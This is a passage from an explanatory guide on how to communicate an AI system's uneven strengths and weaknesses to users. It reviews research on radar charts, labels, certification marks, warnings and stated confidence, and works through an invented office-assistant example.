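A radar chart plots each area's score on its own spoke and joins the scores into a polygon. *Radar Charts*, guidance from the US public health agency CDC, recommends the format for showing strengths and weaknesses, provided the scores share a scale and are not too numerous. Hendrycks and colleagues used one to show GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores in ten cognitive domains. An uneven system produces a striking, spiky shape, which probably explains the format's appeal.

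The trouble is that the shape depends on the order of the spokes. Each pair of neighbouring spokes forms a triangle with the centre. The area of the triangle is half the product of the two scores, multiplied by the sine of the angle between them. For *n* scores, from *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the enclosed area is

area = ½ sin(360°/*n*) × (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + … + *r*ₙ*r*₁)

With four spokes the angle is 90°, and its sine is 1. Take a system that scores 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. If the two strong areas are next to each other, the polygon has an area of

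½ × (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.72

If strong and weak areas alternate, the area is

½ × (1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.40

The system's scores are the same, but the polygon has shrunk by 44%. A second system that scores 0.5 on every axis has an area of 0.50 whatever the order of the axes. It looks worse than the first system in one chart and better in the other, although its average score is lower. *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators* (Feldman, 2012) warned of this kind of reversal.

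The polygon's area can mislead even when the order of the spokes is fixed. A system that scores 0.6 everywhere also has an area of 0.72, so the area does not distinguish it from the uneven system whose strong capabilities are side by side. With three spokes, the order makes no difference because every spoke is next to the other two, but the office assistant's polygon would still fill only 44% of the full triangle, while its average success rate is 68%. The area shrinks faster than the scores because it depends on the products of neighbouring scores. A score of zero, such as GPT-5's for long-term memory storage, removes the triangles on both sides and makes the neighbouring capabilities look weaker too.

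Leaving the polygon unfilled makes its size less noticeable, but its outline still depends on the order of the axes. Observable's *Avoid radar charts* notes that the same data may produce a smooth, symmetrical shape in one order and an irregular shape in another.

Readers also do badly with radar charts in tests. In *Efficacy of information extraction from bar, line, circular, bubble and radar graphs* (2023), 14 people answered 16 questions about transport in different cities. They did best with bar and line graphs and worst with radar graphs. *Off the Radar* compared radar charts with two other circular designs, including the flower chart from the OECD's Better Life Index. Participants performed worst with the radar chart and liked it least.

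In a much larger experiment on circular layouts in general, *Uncovering Strengths and Weaknesses of Radial Visualizations*, Diehl, Beck and Burch had 674 people memorise the positions of coloured cells in square and circular grids. People got 60% right with square grids, taking 1.4 seconds per correct answer, and 55% right with circular ones, taking 1.7 seconds. However, they remembered a single cell better in a circular grid. They also did slightly better with circular grids overall in the second half of the experiment, so some of the difficulty may disappear with practice. Because the experiment used grids rather than radar charts, it is weaker evidence about polygons than the two smaller experiments.

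Radar shapes may be useful for sorting many profiles by type. In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked 15 students to group 50 small star-shaped charts by similarity, 18 times each. Each chart had eight spokes, with either similar or dissimilar scores side by side. Dissimilar neighbours made the shapes spikier and the groups slightly more accurate, with median accuracy scores of 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for similar neighbours. The gap was larger when two spokes carried irrelevant data, at 0.58 compared with 0.52. Eleven students said they could see the groups more clearly with spiky shapes.

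The spikier order, which helped the students recognise profiles, could also help a researcher with 50 AI systems to classify. But it tends to shrink the enclosed area, which can make a good system look weak. An office that has bought one assistant needs to know how large the differences are between the assistant's strong and weak areas, and bars show that better. Significance's *Off the radar* favours circular column charts over radar charts, but warns that readers may compare categories that sit opposite each other, a problem straight bars avoid.

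### Grades and colour-coded labels

Some researchers have proposed labels for AI models that work like the European Union's energy labels for appliances, with letters or colours in place of numbers. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about two prototypes. Each label showed grades for an image-recognition model on properties such as accuracy, robustness and energy use, and an overall grade that combined them.

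The interviewees liked the label's simplicity. One compared using it to shopping for a washing machine, and others said it would help them choose quickly or explain models to customers. But they often misunderstood it. The researchers counted 20 comments showing confusion about how the overall grade combined the separate results, and 14 about the colours or relative scores. One interviewee asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Another thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinated, when it referred to resistance to manipulated images. Two doubted that the measurements could capture what a model is like to use.

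The interviewees knew more about AI than most readers of a capability profile. Eleven classed themselves as engineers or experts, and only one as a beginner. The interviews can't show how common each confusion is, but nonexperts probably have at least as many. The prototypes also showed grades for several properties of a model on one collection of images, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about labels for separate areas of capability.

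An overall grade, like a summary score, can hide uneven performance. If 60% to 79% earned a C, the office assistant would get a single C despite the difference between its letters and its scheduling. Separate grades would show that difference, but the writer would still have to say what each grade or color means for the reader's work, for example "green: use without checking".

Labels affect what people think of AI products. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people advertisements for invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label showing low, medium or high trustworthiness. Higher levels increased trust, willingness to use the product and the price people thought it was worth. Because the products did not exist, the experiment can't show whether people trusted them the right amount.

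People rated unlabeled products about the same as products with a medium label. If readers treat gaps in a profile the same way, they will assume the system is average in any area the writer leaves out. An explicit "not tested" is safer than an empty cell or a missing row. Wording and design can matter too. In an earlier experiment on data security and privacy, Pfeuffer found that text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than graphic labels with the same information.

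### Certification marks and vigilance

A certification mark is even simpler because a product either has it or does not. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. The marks increased trust and willingness to use AI, and eased worries about privacy. But they might not settle concerns about a system's performance, which a capability profile describes.

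Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust, increasing it only among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. The experiments suggest that a seal can raise trust without giving people a clear idea of what was checked.

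Higher trust can make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those with a certified system reported more trust than the others (3.53 compared with 3.19) and slightly less vigilance (3.67 compared with 3.87). After they had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and the direct effects of certification on trust and vigilance had faded. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly, which lowered their trust. But certification made people with an unreliable system more likely to follow its correct advice.

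These figures come second-hand from an AI consultancy, and the drop in vigilance is small. It could still matter for an uneven system, because a certification mark covers the whole product. Staff who relax a little because their assistant is certified may relax as much about scheduling, where 60 of 100 results are wrong, as about letters, where 5 are. The effect may also last longer in areas they seldom use, where they have little experience to correct their first impression.

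A similar problem arises when experts check AI output in advance. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which students treated an "expert-verified" label on AI study materials as a substitute for checking the materials themselves. They trusted the tutor who had checked them, whom they knew from class. That was reasonable as long as the tutor really checked, but a label can stay in place after the checks become cursory or an update changes the model. The researchers recommend recording who checked what, and when.

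### The office assistant as a facts box

For the office, the box below combines the results from the earlier examples with invented figures for the scheduling test and for the people who would otherwise do the work:

| Task | Assistant: usable without changes | Assistant: contains a mistake | Without the assistant: contains a mistake | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling across time zones | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 (our staff) | Check every meeting time |
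| Contract summaries | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 (our paralegals) | Check every summary |
| Letter translations | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 (our translation agency) | Use without checking |
| Any other task | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Check everything |

> We tested 50 meetings, 40 contracts and 200 letters, all drawn at random from last year's files. Because the tests were small, the true number of mistakes per 100 could be from 46 to 72 for meetings, 18 to 45 for contracts and 3 to 9 for letters. The office manager ran the tests in November 2026 and will repeat them after any update.

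The box has no average or overall grade, and it lists scheduling first because staff are likely to expect too much of the assistant there. The column for work done without the assistant gives readers a reason not to follow the advice. The manager accepts five mistakes in 100 letters, but a colleague who is writing to a court may prefer the agency, which makes one in 100.

The box's table and baseline column are based on the drug trials, and its use of counts is based mainly on medical research. Studies of AI products only indirectly support the "not tested" row, the absence of an overall grade and the record of who ran the tests, because those studies examined general labels and study materials. The order of the rows is based on experiments on what people expect of AI, none of which tested a document. The office should therefore show a draft to a few staff and ask which results they would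 check.

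## Writing warnings and descriptions of weak areas

The facts box suits a reader who has the document open. Staff will more often see a line under the chat window or a paragraph in an email, which has no room for a full capability profile. The writer then has to decide what to say about the weak areas. Researchers have tested four kinds of wording, shown here as they might read for the office assistant:

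| Kind of wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." |
| Structured warning | "AI can state false information confidently. Here is an example, and here is why it happens." |
| Limitation statement | "The assistant makes mistakes when a meeting involves more than one time zone." |
| Behaviour description | "The assistant gets 60 of 100 meetings like this one wrong", next to a meeting time it has just suggested |

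A behaviour description is a kind of limitation statement that people see while using the system. It describes how well the system performs on a group of cases they can recognise.

### Generic disclaimers

Generic disclaimers lower expectations of strong areas as well as weak ones, but they have done some good in experiments.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 ChatGPT-written answers to general-knowledge questions. Six were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. In one case, the subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue" and the obvious version changed it to neon green. About half the participants also saw a warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

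People recognised 25% of the subtly false answers without the warning and 32% with it. For the obviously false answers, the warning raised the figure from 48% to 57%. Their ratings of the true answers did not fall, so the warning made them better at telling true answers from false ones, not just more suspicious.

However, the conditions favoured the warning because two thirds of the answers were false. Suspicion was justified far more often than it would be with the office assistant's letters, where 95 of 100 are right. Even with the warning, people missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications, and they were as willing to "like" or share false answers as people who saw no warning.

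*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether a disclaimer changes what people do. The 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. The researchers had selected the advice so that good and bad advice were equally common. For about a quarter of the participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

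On the law school questions, people who saw the reminder were better at following good advice and ignoring bad advice. On the jars, those who saw it moved their answers less towards the advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The favourable result comes from only two exam questions, and the reminder did not significantly increase the number of correct answers.

Both experiments fit the idea that a disclaimer helps when people can find a mistake by looking harder. Someone can reread an argument and spot the flaw, but looking again at a photograph of a jar doesn't reveal how many beans are hidden in the middle. In the office, staff can check a summary against the contract, but they can't check a letter in a language none of them reads.

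Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts, because most participants finished within about 15 minutes. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. A disclaimer under every answer from an AI office assistant is this kind of warning.

### Explaining the risks

A structured warning gives more detail about what can go wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested several versions on 500 American adults, using health questions to chatbots as the example. A control group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. Four other groups first worked through a set of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer.

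Two of these groups read about general risks of language models, and two read about risks specific to health. In each pair, one group also saw cards explaining how the models work, for instance that they generate text by probability. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions.

On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 in the control group and 2.73 in the groups that saw cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards describing health-specific risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards describing general risks, although all the cards used health examples. A warning that starts from what goes wrong in the reader's own work may therefore be more effective than a general warning with an example from the reader's field. The cards on how the models work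 had no clear effect (p = 0.071).

The warnings did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' comments suggest this was because many concluded that they should be cautious and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some also misunderstood the examples. One took a card about privacy to mean that the AI could "pull a real person's medical records". Others dismissed the examples because their own chatbot gave better answers.

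More confidence would not necessarily have been an improvement. In the control group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought these people's trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed participants, whose own confidence rose. People who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and the knowledge measure was a two-question quiz, so they are only weak evidence that the same warning can help one reader decide and leave another unsure.

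The effects also varied by task. The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over search engines by about 0.3 standard deviations, both for medical questions and for help with living with a condition. They made no difference for emotional companionship, where people still preferred the chatbot. A single warning can change behaviour in some areas and not others, and the areas it changes are not necessarily those where the system is weak.

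Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones, so their results can't show whether a trust score of 2.73 is better calibrated than 3.13. The control group also had no cards to work through, so some of the difference may come from spending several minutes thinking about risks, regardless of what the cards said.

Some argue that nobody can put a reliable number on the risks of a general-purpose chatbot, because people can ask it anything, but that a warning can at least describe the context in which harm is likely. Describing the context is reasonable for a company with millions of users, but an office that uses an assistant for three kinds of task can test each one and give the numbers.

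### Naming one limitation

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a warning about one specific weakness. For each of 15 predictions by an AI that classifies skin lesions as harmless or cancerous, 418 British participants rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy on scales from 0 to 100.

The five groups had different introductions to the system. One saw no example predictions. Three groups each saw two predictions, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

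People who learned about the limitation trusted the AI more on average than people who saw no examples (73 out of 100, compared with 67), and their estimates of its accuracy were also about 6 points higher. The limitation itself may not explain the higher trust, because the group that saw the same kinds of example without the limitation averaged 71, and a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

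It is also unclear whether the higher trust was better calibrated. The researchers compared people's trust with six measures of the AI's performance, and only three showed a significant difference in calibration between the limitation group and the group without examples. In every group, average trust did not differ significantly from the share of correct predictions people had seen.

The cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system outweighs what people learn about it in advance.

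Part of that contrast comes from how the researchers measured calibration. Someone who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70 will look well calibrated if the AI was right in 70% of her cases and badly calibrated if it was right in 50%, although she has learned nothing either way. The set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction accounted for a further 5.4%. The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. The experiment gives good reason not to expect much from an introduction, but it does little to support leaving people to learn from experience instead.

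The limitation in this experiment gave people little to act on, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a slight rotation would have changed the result. A warning about meetings that involve more than one time zone gives staff more to act on, because they can easily identify those meetings.

### Giving the success rate

None of these warnings included a success rate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving only a rate. In the study, 545 participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

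The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. The researchers told about half of the participants its accuracy, as both a count and a percentage. The others expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever group they were in, and switched to its guess in 22% to 25% of transcripts.

| AI's accuracy | Switched without knowing the accuracy | Switched knowing the accuracy |
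|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

Disclosure reduced switching to the two weaker AIs. It made no significant difference with the best one, which was about as accurate as people expected. This supports giving the most space to areas where readers' assumptions are wrong.

The effect on people's own accuracy is less certain than the reduction in switching. Among people who didn't know how bad the worst AI was, the share of correct transcripts fell by 5 percentage points after they saw its guesses, while it didn't fall among those who knew. But the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%. The uninformed group had started out ahead, apparently by chance, so it had more to lose.

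People who knew that the worst AI was right only 20% of the time still switched to its guess in 14% of transcripts, although picking one of the three contestants at random would have been right 33% of the time. The 20% figure was clear and described exactly the five transcripts in front of them, but some people also needed to be told to ignore the AI.

### Behaviour descriptions

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the closest experiment to telling users where an uneven system is weak. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, they gave people success rates for particular groups of cases and showed each rate only on the cases it applied to.

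Each of the 225 participants classified 30 items of one kind, either hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and behaviour descriptions. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and told participants that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items. The other ten came from two weak groups, where it was right 40% and 20% of the time. In the reviews task, for example, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared on the ten items from the weak groups and gave either the AI's accuracy on that type of item or how often it confused two categories.

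In the review and bird tasks, people who had the descriptions did better than people who worked alone. In the satellite image task, people who worked alone were already about 90% accurate, and neither the AI's answers alone nor the answers with descriptions made a significant difference overall. The comparison that matters most to a writer is between people who had descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers, and those with descriptions did not score significantly higher overall in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

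Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways the descriptions helped. First, people corrected the AI where a description flagged a weakness. This effect was clear only for two woodpecker species that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without an AI, and adding the descriptions removed this disadvantage.

On the reviews, the descriptions did not help people correct the AI. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who knows that the AI is right 20% of the time can be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. The researchers suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. Adding one sentence to the descriptions could have made this clear.

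People also relied more on the AI where there was no description. On the ordinary reviews, they were roughly 14 percentage points more accurate when they saw the AI's answers than when they worked alone, and roughly 21 points more accurate when other reviews also came with descriptions. The researchers saw the same tendency in all three tasks and consider it the more consistent of the two effects, though the extra gain from the descriptions may have been due to chance. They suggest that an AI seems more reliable when its errors fall into groups that people can predict.

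The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. A writer who tests a draft by asking readers only about trust could therefore miss a change in what they do.

### When a weak area is missing from the list

In the experiment, relying more on the AI for unflagged cases made sense because it was 95% accurate on them. A real list contains only known weaknesses. If a weakness is missing, readers may check that area less than they would with no list.

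Suppose the office assistant does 200 tasks of each kind, and that checking a result always reveals any mistake. Without a list, staff check half of everything. With a list, they check everything on it and a fifth of the rest. (These checking rates are invented, but the direction of the change follows the experiment.)

| Areas on the list | Results checked | Scheduling mistakes missed | Contract mistakes missed | Letter mistakes missed | Total missed |
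|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 300 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 95 |
| Contracts only | 280 | 96 | 0 | 8 | 104 |
| Contracts and scheduling | 440 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The list that names only contracts is accurate, but the office misses more mistakes with it than with no list, because the staff check the worst area less while doing almost as much checking overall.

The same calculation shows when an incomplete list does more harm than good. Let *F* be the number of mistakes in the flagged areas and *U* the number in the others. Let *c* be the share of results that people check without a list, and *d* the share of unflagged results that they check with one. The list changes the number of missed mistakes by

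(*c* − *d*) × *U* − (1 − *c*) × *F*

For the list that names only contracts, this is 0.3 × 130 − 0.5 × 60, or 9 more missed mistakes. An incomplete list is therefore still useful if it covers the areas where most mistakes occur. The writer can't know *U* exactly but can estimate it by checking a random sample of results from areas not on the list.

A list headed "Known problems" encourages readers to assume that everything else is fine. Adding a line for untested tasks, like the one in the facts box, is a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments shows that it prevents the extra reliance.

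A list of weaknesses could also make people rely on an AI system too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested whether "debugging" an AI system helps people rely on it appropriately, cautions that this may happen if seeing the weaknesses fixes people's attention on them. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, however, people tended to rely on the AI more in ordinary cases, perhaps because the descriptions appeared only on the weak cases and so showed where the problem stopped. A writer can mark that boundary in a written warning by naming the strong areas as well.

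### Drafting the warning

Suppose the office's staff guide contains this warning:

> The assistant may produce inaccurate results in some situations. Please use good judgement and verify important information.

It is true, but a reader can't learn from it that the AI is worse at scheduling than at translation, or how to verify anything. The experiments suggest four changes.

The warning should name each weak area in words staff would use, and no more broadly than the results require. "Scheduling" is too broad if the assistant books local meetings correctly, and staff wouldn't call a meeting invitation "temporal reasoning".

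A warning should also give the error rate for the weak area. In the lie-detection experiment, people assumed that the AI was right about 60% of the time until they heard otherwise. If an office says only that its assistant "sometimes" gets meeting times wrong, readers have to guess how often, and their guess may be far below the actual rate of 60 mistakes in 100.

Next, the warning should say what to do instead. People who read about health risks decided to be careful but seldom said how, and people who knew that an AI was wrong about most reviews of a certain type did not reverse its answers. A warning for a clerk should therefore say "Look up each person's local time" rather than "Verify the result," which is too vague.

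The advice must also be worth following. If a wrong result has to be redone from scratch, using the assistant saves time only when

time to check a result < success rate × time to do the task without the assistant

If arranging a meeting by hand takes ten minutes and the assistant succeeds 40% of the time, using it saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than four minutes. If checking takes longer, the advice should be to arrange these meetings without the assistant. If a contract summary takes an hour to write and the assistant succeeds 70% of the time, checking can take up to 42 minutes before the assistant stops saving time.

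Finally, the list should be short. Cabrera and colleagues described only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences, because people who see too many alerts stop reading them. When space is tight, the writer can rank areas by how many mistakes they produce and how serious those mistakes are. An office with 20 such meetings, 50 contracts and 200 letters a month should expect about 12 wrong meeting times, 15 faulty summaries and 10 faulty letters. Scheduling has the highest failure rate, but contracts produce the most mistakes, and a mistake about a contract is probably more serious. Contracts should therefore come first unless staff already know to check them.

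With these changes, and assuming that most of the mistakes in the summaries concerned dates and notice periods, the warning could read:

> Thirty of every 100 contract summaries contain a mistake. Compare each summary with the contract before you use it, starting with dates and notice periods. When a meeting includes people in different time zones, 60 of every 100 meeting times are wrong, so look up each person's local time before you send the invitation. You can use letter translations without checking them, but about 5 of every 100 contain a mistake. If a mistake would be serious, use the translation agency. We have tested only these three tasks, so check everything if you use the assistant for anything else.

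This version is several times as long as the original and will not fit under a chat window. A shorter version can keep the instructions and drop the rates: "Check all contract summaries, all meeting times across time zones, and anything else except letters." Staff can leave only letters unchecked, so the warning also covers weaknesses in other areas that nobody has found yet.

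## Informing people while they use the system

A warning in a staff guide reaches only the people who open the guide, and few of them do so before an ordinary task. The product itself can reach everyone, both when they first use it and whenever an answer appears. In both cases, users weigh any figure it shows against their own impression of how well the system has been doing.

### Stated and experienced accuracy

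The best-known experiments on this are in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). People predicted whether one participant in a speed date would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. In the first experiment, 1,994 people were told either that the model's accuracy in tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or nothing about its accuracy. Halfway through the 40 dates, a screen showed each person their own score and the model's score, which was 80% for everyone.

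Before that screen, people who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's prediction more often than the others. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. In a follow-up experiment where the screen showed a poor score of 55%, having first read 60% or 90% no longer made a significant difference. In another experiment, the wider gap between 50% and 90% still did.

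These participants never found out which predictions were wrong, but the researchers worked out the score for them, which nobody does for office workers.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the task and also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think the model was more likely to be right but had no reliable effect on whether they followed its predictions. Stated and observed accuracy both affected whether they did, and observed accuracy mattered most once people had seen it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that this may be irrational, because the observed score came from only 20 cases. Their concern is reasonable, since 16 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%. But those 20 cases were the user's own, and a published test may have used different ones.

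The bigger problem with an uneven system is that people gain experience mostly with the tasks they use it for most. Each month, the invented office handles 200 letters, 50 contracts and 20 meetings across time zones. A clerk's first 20 results would include about 15 letters, 4 contract summaries and 1 meeting. About 17 of the 20 would be right, but she would know almost nothing about how well the assistant schedules meetings.

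Even experts who get quick feedback often adjust their reliance on AI too late. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On some questions, an AI could answer without consulting anyone, and teams could mute an AI that was losing them points. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but teams made 73% of the decisions later than they would have with perfect foresight. They made another 18% too early, by almost ten questions on average, perhaps because the AI had started badly.

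Gor and colleagues recommend showing people where an AI has succeeded and failed, by subject, as the evidence builds up. They did not test this, but an office could try it with a line such as "Staff corrected 12 of the last 20 meeting times." Such a tally counts only the mistakes people notice, so for letters in a language nobody in the office reads, it would stay at zero however bad the translations were.

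### Teaching by example at first use

Users also need weeks to tally enough cases of a rare task to learn from them. Onboarding, a short training session before first use, can give them experience with such tasks on the first day.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people when to rely on an AI that answered questions about passages of text. People answered a question, found out whether they and the AI were right, saw what similar questions had in common, and wrote down a lesson for themselves. About half of them correctly worked out where the AI went wrong, and they then did better at the task than the others. They may have been more attentive to begin with, so this comparison doesn't prove that the lessons caused the improvement.

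The next version gave people the pattern instead of leaving them to find it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and the program looked for cases that didn't fit the description so that the model could revise it. The first description of one group was highways at night in any weather. Two rounds later, the description also included the fact that the highways were uncongested, which set them apart from other night scenes.

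Each group became a lesson. People tried one case, learned whether they and the AI had got it right, and then read the description of the group, the success rates for people and the AI, and advice on whether to use the AI's answer. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. One task was spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, and the other was answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw the advice beside the AI's answer whenever a case belonged to one of the groups.

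| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and advice beside answers | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without them (p = 0.042). The gain is more impressive because everyone had already read a card much like a facts box. The card gave the average accuracy of people and of the AI, and the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of picture, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights. People who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it. People given a shorter version of the lessons, with feedback on examples but no descriptions of the groups, reached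 80.4% accuracy, which was not significantly better than with no lessons.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had less to learn there because the AI was much better than they were and its explanations often indicated that it could not answer.

Users may therefore learn more from one success and one failure in their own work than from another table. The office could have each new user use the assistant to arrange two meetings, a local one that it gets right and one with Tokyo that it gets wrong, and then explain why the results differ. The office should also give users the measured error rate, since a clerk can't infer from one wrong meeting time whether to expect 6 or 60 errors in every 100.

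### Uncertainty in the system's own words

Some products put the doubt into the answer itself. A gallery of interface designs from Microsoft includes an answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but…", taken from an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024). Such first-person phrases can have a very strong effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

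| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to attribute to chance, and few writers would expect it. As with "likely", people do not read these words as a scale. They relied on an answer with no expression of confidence as often as on one marked "fairly sure", so they seem to take a plain answer as a fairly confident one. "I'm not sure" almost stopped them from relying on the answer. If the assistant opened every contract summary that way, staff might discard the 70 good summaries in every 100 along with the 30 bad ones.

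Ideally, the wording of a model's answer would reflect how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the wording falls short of this. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer, which users don't normally see. They then had the model explain the answer, and asked people to estimate from the explanation how likely the answer was to be right. In an invented example, the model's probability is 46% and the reader's estimate is 95%.

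The 122 participants who saw the models' usual explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording and length. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the opening words to the model's probability, so that low-probability answers began with words expressing doubt, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

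The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so someone who expected the model's usual performance would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, though. An office can easily act on that effect by asking for short answers in areas where staff can't check the reasoning.

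An AI's confident wording may also affect users' self-confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after they stopped using the AI.

Explanations are most useful when people can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the American law school entrance test. People who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw only the answers recovered from 27.5%. Those who saw explanations also agreed with more of the AI's right answers. Citations had a more worrying effect on the 46 doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Doctors who were initially wrong adopted correct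 advice 77% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 34% when none did. But doctors who were initially right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 92% when none did. The study compared advice that happened to have supporting citations with advice that did not, so other differences between the cases may explain part of these gaps.

### Stated confidence and measured success rates

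The office's 70% figure for contracts is a measured success rate, because staff counted the usable summaries. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model produces about one answer, and it can be wrong like any other output.

One advantage of stated confidence is that it could help the manager find the 30 bad summaries in every 100, provided it were higher for good summaries than for bad ones. The measured rate can't do this because it is the same for every contract.

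Confidence scores were a poor guide in the quiz tournaments. On some questions, teams gave their own answer first and then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems. The scores did little to predict whether a team would switch to an AI's answer. When the players and the AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence was hardly better than chance. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it immediately.

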